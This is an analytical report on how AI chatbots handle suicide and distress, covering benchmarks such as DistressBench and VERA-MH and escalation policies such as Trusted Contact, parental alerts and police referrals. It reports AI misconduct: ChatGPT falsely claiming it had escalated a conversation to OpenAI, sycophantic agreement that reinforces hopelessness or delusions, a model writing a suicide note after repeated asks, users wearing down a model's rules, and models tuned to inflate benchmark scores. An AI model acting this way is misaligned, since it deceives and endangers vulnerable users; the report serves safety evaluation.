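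Newer tests grade what the chatbot's reply offers. One of the most detailed is *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, October 2026), from Scale AI, a company that produces training data and evaluations for AI developers. *DistressBench* scored 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide, self-harm and severe distress.

### How DistressBench works

Licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of every conversation. The conversations cover 23 kinds of situation, including suicide planning, the aftermath of an attempt, grief and psychosis. The user sends one message in 299 conversations and three messages in nearly all of the other 419.

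Each conversation has its own list of 6 to 20 criteria for a good reply, such as giving the 988 Lifeline's number. A small Google model drafted most of the lists from the clinicians' notes. The clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria, added many of their own, and weighted each criterion from 1 to 20 by its importance in that conversation. The model under test replies to every message from the user, but only its last reply counts toward the score.

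Three AI judges (Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro) decide separately whether the reply meets each criterion, and the majority wins. The score for a conversation is the share of the total weight that the reply earns:

S = Σ(wᵢ × ℓᵢ) ÷ Σwᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if it doesn't. An invented example with six criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
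|---|---|---|
| Makes no harmful suggestion | 20 | Yes |
| Recognizes that the person may be suicidal | 18 | Yes |
| Gives the 988 Lifeline's number | 16 | No |
| Responds with empathy | 12 | Yes |
| Suggests something to ease the distress now | 10 | No |
| Says that it is not a clinician | 4 | No |

The reply earns 50 of the 80 points, so it scores 62.5%. A model's overall score is its average across all 718 conversations, each run three times.

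To check the judges, three clinicians independently graded replies to 75 of the conversations. Rein and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The judges' majority verdict had an average kappa of 0.73 with individual clinicians, who averaged 0.64 with one another. The researchers had picked this panel of judges from 455 possible panels because it agreed best with the clinicians, which could have inflated the 0.73. But the figure hardly fell when they repeated the selection and tested agreement on conversations they had held back.

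### Recognizing a crisis and acting on it

The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%. The median was 71.4%, and the lowest score was 41.2%. Reference replies that clinicians wrote or edited scored 98.7%, so it is possible to meet nearly all the criteria. But the median model met every criterion in only 2.3% of conversations.

The table shows the share of weighted criteria that models met in each of the seven dimensions. The best score in each row may come from a different model.

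| Dimension | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralizing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognizing the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Giving suitable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Saying it is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

De-escalation here means offering practical steps that reduce the person's distress. Several models scored above 85% on compassion but below 50% on de-escalation, so their replies were kind but gave the person little to do next. The last row looks worse but matters less, because clinicians cut disclaimers to about 5% of the total weight. The drafting model had put a disclaimer in every list, whether or not the situation called for one.

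Rein and colleagues also found that in 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it missed at least one of the resource actions the clinicians had specified. Even Muse Spark 1.2 did this in 15.9% of the conversations where it recognized the crisis.

The researchers read a random sample of 200 of the failures and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help during the conversation, and 82% did so in the final reply. Only 5.5% offered none, or about 2% of all the conversations in which a model recognized the crisis. In about a fifth of the sampled conversations with several messages, the model had suggested human help earlier but didn't repeat it at the end. The grading rule counts that as a failure, though a person who had already read the suggestion might not have needed it twice. Most of the 35.3% failure rate therefore reflects incomplete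 or generic advice, such as "talk to a professional" where the clinician wanted a particular service or safety step.

One model, Claude Fable 5, returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user became increasingly agitated, but only 0.8% in those about planning suicide. Some filter was evidently reacting to agitation more than to danger. Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model, and people using the Claude app may not encounter it.

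The next version, Claude Fable 5.1, returned an empty reply in only 1.7% of attempts, and the overall score rose from 69.4% to 71.6%. But on the conversations that both versions answered, the newer one scored slightly lower (72.6%, compared with 74.9%). A comparison of two model versions should measure both how often each one replies and how good its replies are.

### Would a higher score mean better help?

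The users in DistressBench send three scripted messages, so the third is the same however good or bad the first two replies were. A real person might leave after a cold reply, or disclose a plan after a good one. Three messages are also very few, given that the average 988 Lifeline text conversation lasts 53 minutes.

Longer replies tend to score higher because they have more chances to meet a criterion. Muse Spark 1.2 typically wrote 747 words in its final reply, while the median for all the models was 320. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, Muse Spark 1.2 fell from first place to seventh. The adjustment is probably too harsh, since a safety plan and a phone number add length. Still, 747 words is a lot to read on a phone during a crisis, and a model tuned to raise its score could easily learn to write even more.

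A model drafted 659 of the 718 reference replies, and clinicians who had the criteria in front of them edited the drafts, so the references' 98.7% score does not measure how well people do. A responder writing to a stranger in a live conversation would probably score lower.

There is also a possible conflict of interest, because Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025 and Meta's models took the top three places. Rein and colleagues regraded the replies with three other judges, none from Meta, and got the same top five in the same order. Favoritism in the grading is therefore unlikely, but the criteria themselves could still happen to suit the way Meta trains its models.

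A more basic problem is that clinicians barely agree on what a good reply is. The three clinicians usually agreed on whether a reply contained a specific thing, such as a crisis line, but they agreed hardly more than chance would predict on whether they would send it. The replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, and those they wouldn't send met 58.2%. The score therefore measures what a reply contains fairly reliably, but it is a weak measure of whether an expert would approve of it.

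The models' choices also often differed from the clinicians'. The researchers showed each model its reply beside one that met a criterion it had missed. Most of the weighted score that the models lost was on criteria that a model could apply correctly once it saw them, but it still judged its own reply better. When the missed criterion concerned resources, 39% of the models' written explanations defended leaving them out.

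This may be more than models justifying their mistakes, because follow-up interviews with Lifeline callers found no clear link between referrals and better outcomes. The interviews did link better outcomes to working on the problem with the counselor, which supports the criteria on de-escalation. DistressBench can't settle the question because it has no outcome data.

### Tests with simulated users

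*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a second AI model plays the user and, unlike a script, can react to the chatbot's replies. The model works from one of 100 personas. Of these, 30 are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk, and 10 at no risk, as a comparison. Each conversation can last up to 30 turns.

The model simulating people in distress at first wrote polished paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely. The team then instructed it to match its persona's way of writing and to leave when the chatbot had nothing more to offer. After that, the simulated users ended many conversations early, a kind of failure that a script of three messages can't capture.

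An AI judge then answers up to 35 questions about each conversation. The questions cover five areas: detecting possible risk, confirming it, guiding the person to human care, being supportive, and staying within an AI's limits. In each area, the judge checks for the most serious failures first and stops when it finds one. Its chance-corrected agreement with clinicians was at least 0.77, about the same as clinicians' agreement with one another.

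Rein and colleagues report that a separate study applied VERA-MH to ten general-purpose models and found that none scored above 30 out of 100 on guiding the user to human care. The models did best at detecting risk. DistressBench results show the same pattern, although the median score of 70.3% on resources looks far better than 30. Part of this gap is probably due to scoring, because VERA-MH gives a conversation its top rating in an area only if the judge finds no failure there, whereas DistressBench gives partial credit. Both tests also assume that guiding people to human care is right, so their agreement is evidence of how the models behave, not of whether that behavior helps.

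VERA-MH comes largely from staff at Spring Health, a mental health company that also builds AI. Spring Health advertises a score of 82 for its own system, reached after repeated rounds of improvement. The personas are public, so any developer could tune a model to them, as Belli and colleagues acknowledge. The code is also public, so buyers can check advertised scores themselves. Running the test on one company's model costs about $220.

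The largest recent test, which is also the most encouraging, came from Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior. On August 31, 2026, it published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. More than 30 clinical experts, including staff of Crisis Text Line, helped define the 14 behaviors Transluce graded. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) explains that AI companies scanned a week of real chats and passed on anonymized patterns to make the simulated users more realistic.

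In these simulations, the newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected people with human help much more often than older models. The newer models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Older failures, including those behind some well-known deaths, are therefore a poor guide to how current models reply to an obvious crisis. Transluce could test the older models only through the interface for software developers, so they may have behaved differently in the apps people used at the time.

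The remaining failures are harder to catch. Newer models still sometimes helped with a story about suicide, or a farewell note to loved ones, when details earlier in the conversation suggested that the user was writing about themselves. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Fried and Mills, "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task." A crisis responder would treat a request for help with such a note as a reason to ask about suicide at once, but a chatbot gets many requests for help with writing, and most are harmless.

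Transluce also found that the consumer apps were generally no safer than the developer versions, apart from their banners showing crisis resources. This is useful because most outside tests, including DistressBench and VERA-MH, use the developer versions.

Smaller tests give mixed results on which model is best. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on a test by the company mpathic, for which 50 clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns. The six models tested generally handled explicit risk better than subtle signs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, came 20th out of 25 in DistressBench.

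OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra beat GPT-5.6 Sol in DistressBench, but Sol did better in a test described in *Introducing CARE*, from Rosebud, which makes an AI journaling app. In Rosebud's test, the newer GPT-6 Astra failed critically in nine of its 50 replies (18%). Those replies came from only five prompts, each run ten times, so a single prompt could account for all nine failures. A developer choosing a model should test the candidates on the kind of conversation its own product handles and give little weight to differences of a few points on someone else's ranking.

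### Why long conversations are riskier

Some of the added risk comes simply from having more replies, even if the model never gets any worse. If each reply has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, a conversation of 40 replies has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.995⁴⁰) of containing at least one harmful reply.

Models may get worse as a conversation goes on. A model writes each reply as a continuation of everything before it, including its own earlier replies. If those replies have gone along with a story in which death is a release, the next one may do the same. A filter that checks each message separately also won't connect a harmless-looking request with an important disclosure made a hundred messages earlier. Saltz and Leibowicz note that users can also gradually talk a model out of its rules, and they cite an essay by a writer who did this while he was actively suicidal.

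Evidence that chatbots' replies get worse as conversations get longer is limited, although both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged the problem. In DistressBench, models averaged 74.2% on conversations with one user message and 68.5% on longer ones. But the longer conversations may simply have been harder, and three messages is still a short conversation. Rein and colleagues tried to measure the decline turn by turn, but had to withdraw the result because clinicians' ratings of single turns almost never agreed beyond chance.

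They also published 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to get bad replies from one small Google model. The testers succeeded in 18. The model's most common failure, in 15 conversations, was agreeing with the user in a crisis. It encouraged emotional dependence in ten conversations and reinforced psychosis in ten. The 90% failure rate is a poor guide to how often the model would fail with ordinary users, because the testers were skilled and concentrated on situations where building rapport worked best. Each label also covers a whole conversation, so readers can't tell from the labels whether the failures came late.

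A chatbot can also fail by withdrawing from the user. Judd and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found that one open model became less likely to invite the user to keep talking as signs of suicide risk built up. They warn that a person may feel dismissed or abandoned as a result. Tests of long conversations should therefore check whether replies become colder, as well as whether they become more permissive.

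### How agreement can confirm hopelessness

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. As a result, chatbots tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with users even when they are wrong. This is a nuisance in most conversations, but it can be dangerous for someone who is suicidal, because the belief the chatbot agrees with may be contributing to the crisis.

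Saltz and Leibowicz describe a theory of suicide in which the wish to die comes from believing both that one is a burden to others and that one doesn't belong. Suppose a user writes that their family would be better off without them. A sycophantic chatbot might reply that it makes sense to feel this way after everything they have been through, and that few people would understand. Although this sounds kind, it affirms the user's belief that they are a burden and adds to their sense that they don't belong. The user may then treat both beliefs as settled in their next message, and a model that keeps agreeing will build on them.

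A skilled clinician accepts that a person feels like a burden, then suggests looking together at whether it is true. This is difficult for humans too, because a challenge that comes too early can feel like an argument. But training a model to please users can teach it to skip the second step, and high user ratings may reinforce this. This is another reason to distrust thumbs-up ratings as a measure of crisis support.

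### What OpenAI's safety summaries changed

OpenAI's main published response to the problem of missing context is the safety summary, a short note about earlier signs of danger. A separate model trained for safety reasoning writes these notes, which ChatGPT has been able to use since May 2026.

OpenAI tested the May updates on conversations written to resemble difficult, high-risk cases and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. This "safe-response performance" improved by 50% in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm. It improved by 39% across separate conversations, on the model that was then ChatGPT's default.

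Those gains sound large, but OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates. If the share of safe replies rose by half, the number of failures left could be almost anything:

| Safe replies before | Safe replies after | Failures remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 60% | 90% | 10% |

Because the share of intended safe replies rose by half and can't exceed 100%, it was at most 67% for the older system. At least a third of that system's replies in the test were therefore not the intended safe ones. By the same reasoning, the figure is at least 28% for the test across conversations. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so these are not failure rates for ordinary users.

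OpenAI also graded the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could mean that nearly all the notes had trivial errors, or that two-thirds were perfect and a third scored only 3. The difference matters because an error in a safety summary could make the next conversation less careful than it would have been with no note. In the veteran's case, the responder's notes contained a similar mistake, wrongly recording that a relative had the means of suicide.

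Outside tests will probably miss any benefit from the summaries. VERA-MH, for example, treats each conversation as independent and uses only the developer version of a model. An outsider would need to use test accounts in the real app, holding a worrying conversation on one day and making an ambiguous request on another. OpenAI could make its own results much more useful by publishing the share of safe replies before and after it added the summaries.

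### What the companies say they do

Saltz and Leibowicz compared the public policies of six AI companies as of February 2026. The table shows those policies alongside each company's best DistressBench score.

| Company | Stated approach, February 2026 | Best DistressBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Train Claude not to agree with hopeless thoughts; show a crisis banner when software detects suicide or self-harm | 71.6% |
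| DeepSeek | No published policy on self-harm | 69.7% |
| Google | Filter dangerous content; send likely self-harm cases to crisis resources without continuing the conversation | 68.9% |
| Meta | Give developers a model that detects self-harm content, so that they can block it | 88.4% |
| OpenAI | Validate feelings, suggest grounding exercises (ways to focus on the present) and direct people to hotlines and professional care | 76.4% |
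| xAI | Prohibit content that promotes self-harm; share crisis resources, reportedly inconsistently | Not tested |

OpenAI has since added safety summaries and Trusted Contact, which can alert someone the user has chosen. The other companies may also have changed their policies since February.

A published policy seems to be a poor guide to how a model replies. DeepSeek had no published policy, yet its best model scored about the same as Google's and only slightly below Anthropic's. Meta's policy was mostly about blocking content, yet its newest models did best at offering help. The mismatch is partly because policies also cover app banners and filters, which DistressBench doesn't grade. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), an earlier evaluation of crisis replies, concluded that safety engineering mattered more than a model's size or whether its weights were public. The wide gaps in DistressBench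 between models of similar ability are consistent with this conclusion.

The policies differ most on whether a chatbot should keep talking once it has detected a crisis. Google's stated approach was to stop and point to crisis resources, while OpenAI's was to stay and offer support. Stopping is simple to test and avoids the failures that occur in long conversations. But Saltz and Leibowicz argue that ending a conversation with a phone number isn't necessarily adequate support. A person who turned to a chatbot because they couldn't face a hotline may also close the app. Staying is probably better for most people, provided the developer has shown that the chatbot's replies remain safe throughout long conversations. None of the companies has published figures that show this.

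## Deciding when to bring in someone else

A chatbot can't sit with someone or take them to a hospital, so a person who has already acted, or is about to, needs someone who can reach them in person. The chatbot's developer has to decide in advance whom the system will involve and how much say the user gets. The steps below run from the least to the most intrusive.

| Step | Who finds out | Who decides |
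|---|---|---|
| Give a helpline number | Nobody, unless the person gets in touch | The person |
| Make a warm handoff | A responder | The person, by agreeing to it |
| Alert a chosen contact | One friend or relative | The person in advance, then the company |
| Alert a parent | The parents | The company, if the parents have set this up |
| Send a mobile crisis team | Health workers, and anyone at home | The service, ideally with the person's agreement |
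| Send emergency services | Police or paramedics, and perhaps the neighbors | The service, without consent if necessary |

### Giving a number or making the connection

Giving someone a helpline number does little harm if they don't need it, but the number is easy to ignore. ChatGPT referred Sophie Rottenberg to 988, and NPR reports that it is unclear whether she ever used it.

A warm handoff requires less of the person. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. Those patients were not necessarily in a suicidal crisis, and a health care provider made the connection, so the finding is only weak evidence about chatbots. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that connected suicidal users directly to human support.

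Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that she would like AI companies to work with services such as 988, perhaps by having a trained person join the chat. The chatbot could ask permission, open a 988 chat in the same window, and pass on a short summary that the user has read and approved, so the user wouldn't have to explain everything again. The summary should be optional. Under the 988 Lifeline's *Terms of Service*, people can use the line without identifying themselves and can decline referrals to other services. A handoff that automatically sent a name or transcript would take that choice away.

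A chatbot must also never claim to have contacted someone when it can't. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* describes a user named Brooks, who had come to believe, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had made a mathematical discovery. When he realized it was false, ChatGPT told him it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI for review, then repeatedly assured him that it had, though it had no way to do so. Brooks was not suicidal, but the same false promise could leave a suicidal person waiting for help that isn't coming.

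### When crisis services send help

Under its privacy policy, Crisis Text Line may contact emergency services (active rescue) if, for example, someone's messages show that they want to die, intend and are able to act on that wish, plan to do so soon, and are unwilling or unable to make the situation safer. Writing "I'm feeling suicidal" does not necessarily meet that threshold.

In the procedure that Crisis Text Line published in 2020, a supervisor decides whether the texter is likely to act without intervention. If so, the supervisor uses the texter's phone number and carrier to contact a local 911 center while the responder keeps texting.

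Most people at imminent risk never reach the point of an active rescue. In 2023 Crisis Text Line classed 3% of its conversations as imminent risk and said that 69% of those texters became safer during the conversation. The remaining 31% amounts to just under 1% of all conversations, which fits the service's statement that 99% end without an active rescue. More recently, *Interconnected Issue #1* reported that about a quarter of conversations involve suicidal thoughts and fewer than 1% need emergency services. So fewer than about one in 25 conversations involving suicidal thoughts leads to a rescue.

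Rescue is somewhat more common on the telephone. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal* (Drapeau, 2024) analyzed reports from centers in the 988 network, whose policy allows emergency services only as a last resort or when an attempt is in progress. Between late 2019 and 2023, one group of centers sent emergency services for 38,759 of 1,968,317 calls, or 2%. The caller agreed in 43% of those cases and did not agree in 42%. In another 14%, emergency services could not find the person.

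That last figure matters for AI companies because they may know less about a user's location than a phone service does. Even 988 counselors can't see a caller's exact location. According to CBS News' *Will 988 call the police*, they can in rare situations ask a 911 dispatcher to try to trace the call. An AI company may have only an email address and an approximate location from the user's internet connection, so more of its rescues could go to the wrong place.

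Centers also differ over when to act. Drapeau cites 2007 data from four centers, one of which sent emergency services on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%. The second center's callers may have been in more danger, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference. The definition of imminent risk leaves a lot to the counselor's judgment, and Drapeau quotes a psychiatric critic who wrote that the word "imminent" "casts a spell of certitude where none exists". A company that adopted "imminent risk" as its threshold would have the same problem unless it gave reviewers worked examples and checked how often they agreed.

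Some places can send a mobile crisis team of medics and mental health workers instead of the police. Crisis Connections' *2025 & Early 2026 Impact Reports* (2026) says that a single US crisis center dispatched such a team 6,129 times in 2025. Drapeau suggests that crisis services should prefer these teams to emergency services when someone needs help in person. An AI company would have to know where a team is available at that moment, which is another reason to go through a local crisis center instead of calling 911 itself.

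### Whether active rescue does more good than harm

The case for active rescue is clearest when someone has already started an attempt. They may need medical treatment within minutes, and they may be too confused, frightened or ill to ask for it. Drapeau describes a study from 2003 and 2004 in which researchers listened to calls at US crisis centers and heard 33 attempts in progress. Counselors sent emergency services in only six of them. Eight callers changed their minds, but in ten cases the counselors took no step toward a rescue. In response, the network wrote its rules on imminent risk. When researchers studied eight of its centers in 2012, counselors sent emergency services in 77% of attempts in progress.

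The case against rescue is that people who fear it may hide how much danger they are in, or never make contact. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 US adults that Drapeau cites, 41% were concerned that using 988 would bring the police, 40% that they would be forced into a hospital, and 23% that they would end up in jail. (CBS News reported about one in five for the first two fears, perhaps because it counted only people who were more strongly concerned.) People with experience of suicidal crises told Saltz and Leibowicz that some people avoid helplines because they fear rescue. Saltz and Leibowicz add that rescue can be especially fraught for minority groups at higher risk of police violence.

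Crisis services often answer this fear by pointing out that few contacts end in a rescue. CBS News put involuntary rescues at around 1% of 988 callers. That should reassure someone who is lonely or panicking, but much less so someone with a plan, because about 25% of calls that centers classed as imminent risk led to an involuntary dispatch. The people with the most reason to disclose are also the most likely to have help sent without their consent, so a chatbot would mislead them by quoting the 1%.

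Data on how people fare after a rescue are hard to find. The network records what counselors sent and whether emergency services located the person, but not whether the person got treatment, whether it helped, or whether they would contact a crisis line again. A simple comparison of people who had a rescue with people who didn't would be misleading, because counselors send help to those in most danger. If some centers dispatch far more often than others for similar callers, a better test would be to compare what happens to the centers' callers over the following year.

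A service could instead promise never to send help without consent. That promise would probably bring in some people who now stay away, but some people would also die who could have been saved by a rescue they didn't want. Nobody can weigh these groups against each other without knowing how big they are. ChatGPT is close to a very large test of such a policy, because OpenAI has said that it does not refer self-harm cases to the police, but the company has not published what happens to these users.

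### Alerting someone the user has chosen

OpenAI's main alternative is to contact someone the user already trusts. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that the company began releasing on May 7, 2026. It works in five steps:

1. An adult user names one other adult, who must accept the invitation within a week. Otherwise the feature stays off.
2. Software looks for conversations in which the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
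3. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to reach out first, and suggests ways to begin.
4. A small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text or app notification.

The message gives the general reason, asks the contact to check in, and links to advice on having the conversation. It contains no transcript or details of the chat.

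This design deals with several objections to active rescue. The user agrees in advance, presumably while calm, and picks the contact. The warning in the third step also gives the user a chance to tell the contact in their own words. But someone determined to act could use that warning to log off or to tell the contact that everything is fine.

Leaving out the details protects privacy but keeps the contact from knowing how urgent the situation is. Someone who gets the message at midnight has to guess whether to call in the morning or drive over now. When users set up the feature, OpenAI could let them choose whether alerts may include a warning that the danger seems immediate.

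A one-hour review is fast for content moderation but slow for a suicidal crisis. The veteran who texted the Veterans Crisis Line in 2021 described a plan at 10:30 p.m. and died at 11:40, so a review that took the full hour would have left a contact ten minutes to read the message and act. Finishing in under an hour is also only a goal. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at the company that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in ChatGPT messages. Until the reviewers decide, the chatbot should offer a faster way to get help, such as calling 988.

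The police may still visit a user who has chosen a contact, because the contact may call for help. In Drapeau's analysis of data from 988 for April to September 2021, people who called about someone else at imminent risk were involved in 1,316 involuntary dispatches and 744 voluntary ones. Users should know this could happen before they name anyone.

The feature also can't help people who never turn it on. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reported that setting it up may be hard for someone in crisis. OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but didn't say how many people had signed up or how often the feature had sent an alert. Wilcox pointed out that a user can switch to an account with no contact, and that a lonely person could feel worse if a friend turns down the invitation. She called the feature a small step in the right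 direction.

### Alerting parents

Since September 2025, OpenAI has offered alerts to parents who link their account to their teenager's. Parents can't read the conversations. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a parent may get a notification if software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, and it includes only the information needed to keep the teenager safe.

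Parents have a stronger claim to be told than a friend does, since they are responsible for the child and can take them to a doctor. But the teenager didn't choose them as a trusted contact, and some teenagers are in danger from a parent. Reviewers therefore need a way to withhold an alert when the conversation mentions abuse at home, and someone else they can contact instead.

*ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers an October 2026 report that concluded the alerts to parents don't always arrive. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media also reached that judgment that week, after tests in which the product failed in five key areas. A missing alert could mean that the software flagged nothing, that a reviewer decided against sending one, or that the message wasn't delivered.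 OpenAI could show which of these is most common by running test accounts through the whole system and publishing how many alerts arrive and how long they take.

Failing to send an alert may be worse than having no alert feature, because parents who expect to hear from the company could take its silence to mean that their child is safe.

### What Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT

Sophie Rottenberg's death shows why it is hard to say how much alerts would help. She used ChatGPT for recipes and cover letters, and also as a therapist named Harry, using a prompt she had found online. Their conversations ran to nearly 1,800 pages. When she wrote that she had suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT praised her courage and gave her a long list that included therapy, a safety plan and 988. Her mother, Laura Reiley, told NPR that Sophie probably found this easy to ignore because so much of it was bullet points.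 ChatGPT refused Sophie's first two requests for a suicide note but wrote one when she asked a third time.

A crisis responder could have brought in a supervisor after the first of those requests, but ChatGPT had nobody to bring in. Sophie died in February 2025, before OpenAI introduced parental alerts or Trusted Contact.

Reiley believes that the chatbot kept her daughter Sophie from confiding in people. Without it, she says, Sophie would have told more to a friend, a therapist or her parents, and might be alive. This is plausible, because people who can unburden themselves to software at any hour may feel less pressure to tell anyone else. But shame can also keep someone silent without any chatbot, and Reiley describes her daughter as deeply ashamed of falling apart. Sophie did not hide everything, either. In an essay reposted by Up@dawn 2.0 (2025), Reiley writes that two months before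 her death Sophie "broke her pact with Harry" and confided in her parents.

If ChatGPT had alerted Sophie's family automatically, they might have learned much sooner how bad things were, or she might have stopped telling ChatGPT. Even if an automatic alert doubled the chance that a disclosure led to real help, the policy would do more harm than good if it deterred more than half of the people who would otherwise have disclosed. Nobody has a good estimate of either number.

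Trusted Contact reduces this problem by leaving the choice to the user, but people who hide their suicidal thoughts from everyone are probably the least likely to name a contact. For them, the most useful step may come before any alert. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, said ChatGPT never explored why Sophie didn't want to tell her therapist. Even without a reviewer or a contact's phone number, it could have asked what she feared would happen, told her that many people have been in her position and found someone to talk to, and helped her write two sentences to bring to her next appointment.

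### Threats to other people and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

AI companies already contact the police about users who may harm others. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for the user's messages about gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed them, according to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it saw no credible and imminent planning. In February 2026, the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed eight people.

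OpenAI's vice president for global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government two weeks later. The company had made its criteria more flexible, so reviewers could refer someone who never mentioned a target, means or time. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account. After the police named the attacker, OpenAI also discovered that the same person had been using a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

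The letter dates the work on the criteria to "several months ago", so OpenAI may have begun to loosen them before the shooting. If so, nobody seems to have applied the new criteria to the banned account in time. A company that lowers its threshold should review the serious cases it closed under the old one, starting with the most recent.

The case also shows the limits of banning someone. A ban stops one account from getting answers, but it doesn't protect the people the user might hurt, and it can prevent the company from seeing what the user does next. Banning a suicidal user would also take away something they may rely on.

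Tumbler Ridge may show that companies should refer far more people, but everyone who reads those posts now knows what followed. In June 2025, OpenAI's reviewers presumably saw them among many other violent messages, most of whose writers would never hurt anyone. The reviewers also had no way to ask questions, so they could only judge what the user had already chosen to type. Crisis Text Line's responders, who hear about thoughts of killing someone else two or three times a week according to *Everybody Hurts 2020* (2020), ask about the plan, the method and the timing.

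Van Dort explains that US law allows a provider to disclose messages if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, but doesn't require it to. The European Union requires large platforms to report suspected crimes that seriously threaten life or safety, so its rule probably doesn't cover someone who threatens only themselves. Van Dort proposes requiring US companies to send serious threats to a central tip line, where independent experts would decide whether to involve the police. This would take a hard decision away from companies, which have their own reputations and legal risks to consider.

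OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). That is about two a day worldwide. The company gave no breakdown, so the figure does not show how many were justified. Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. That report would be most useful if it included how many referrals led the police to a real threat and how many sent them to someone harmless.

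### The policy on self-harm

OpenAI treats danger to oneself differently from danger to others. In August 2025 it wrote that it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", out of respect for privacy. In its April 2026 statement on community safety, it promises to notify the police of an imminent and credible risk of harm "to others". For users at risk of self-harm, it describes offering crisis resources, encouraging them to contact professionals or loved ones and, in the most serious cases, advising them to seek emergency help. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that reported suicidal users to the police.

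So the policy from August 2025 appears to stand, but OpenAI could still make exceptions. Its rules on user data, which Van Dort quotes, allow disclosure to prevent an emergency involving danger of death to "a person", who could be the user. Someone deciding what to tell ChatGPT would have to piece this together from several documents. Crisis Text Line's threshold is easier to find. An AI company could publish a similar one, stating what would make it contact someone, whom it would contact, and what it would never do without consent.

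OpenAI has good reasons to be slower than a crisis line to send the police. People who text a crisis line know that a person will read their messages and may act on them, while many chatbot users expect neither. OpenAI also can't reliably tell where someone is, and it serves some countries where a police visit could be much more dangerous than in others. But under its policy, if a user says they have already begun a suicide attempt, has named no contact and won't call for help, OpenAI sends no one to help them. It could reasonably make an exception for attempts in progress, when waiting is most dangerous and the signs are clearest, provided a trained person confirms the case and local emergency services can find the user.

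### How many alerts would be right

The choice of step also depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and 0.15% of them, or 1.8 million, are at risk in a given week. Its software catches 90% of these, or 1.62 million, and misses 180,000. It also wrongly flags some of the other 1,198 million. The share of flags that are right is

(p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

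where p is the share of users at risk, s is the share of those the software catches, and f is the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags.

| False alarm rate | False alarms a week | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 million | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1.2 million | 57% |
| 0.015% | 180,000 | 90% |

Even if a detector wrongly flags only one user in a hundred, seven of every eight people it flags would not be at risk. For nine in ten flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one user in 6,700. A small company with the same rates would get the same percentages, because they don't depend on the number of users.

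"At risk" in this example means having shown signs of suicidal planning or intent. The threshold for active rescue is much higher. If one in ten of those users were in imminent danger, a detector with a 0.1% false alarm rate would flag about 1.4 million people a week, and again only 12% of them would be in imminent danger. No company could send the police to all of them, and most of the visits would frighten someone who was not in imminent danger.

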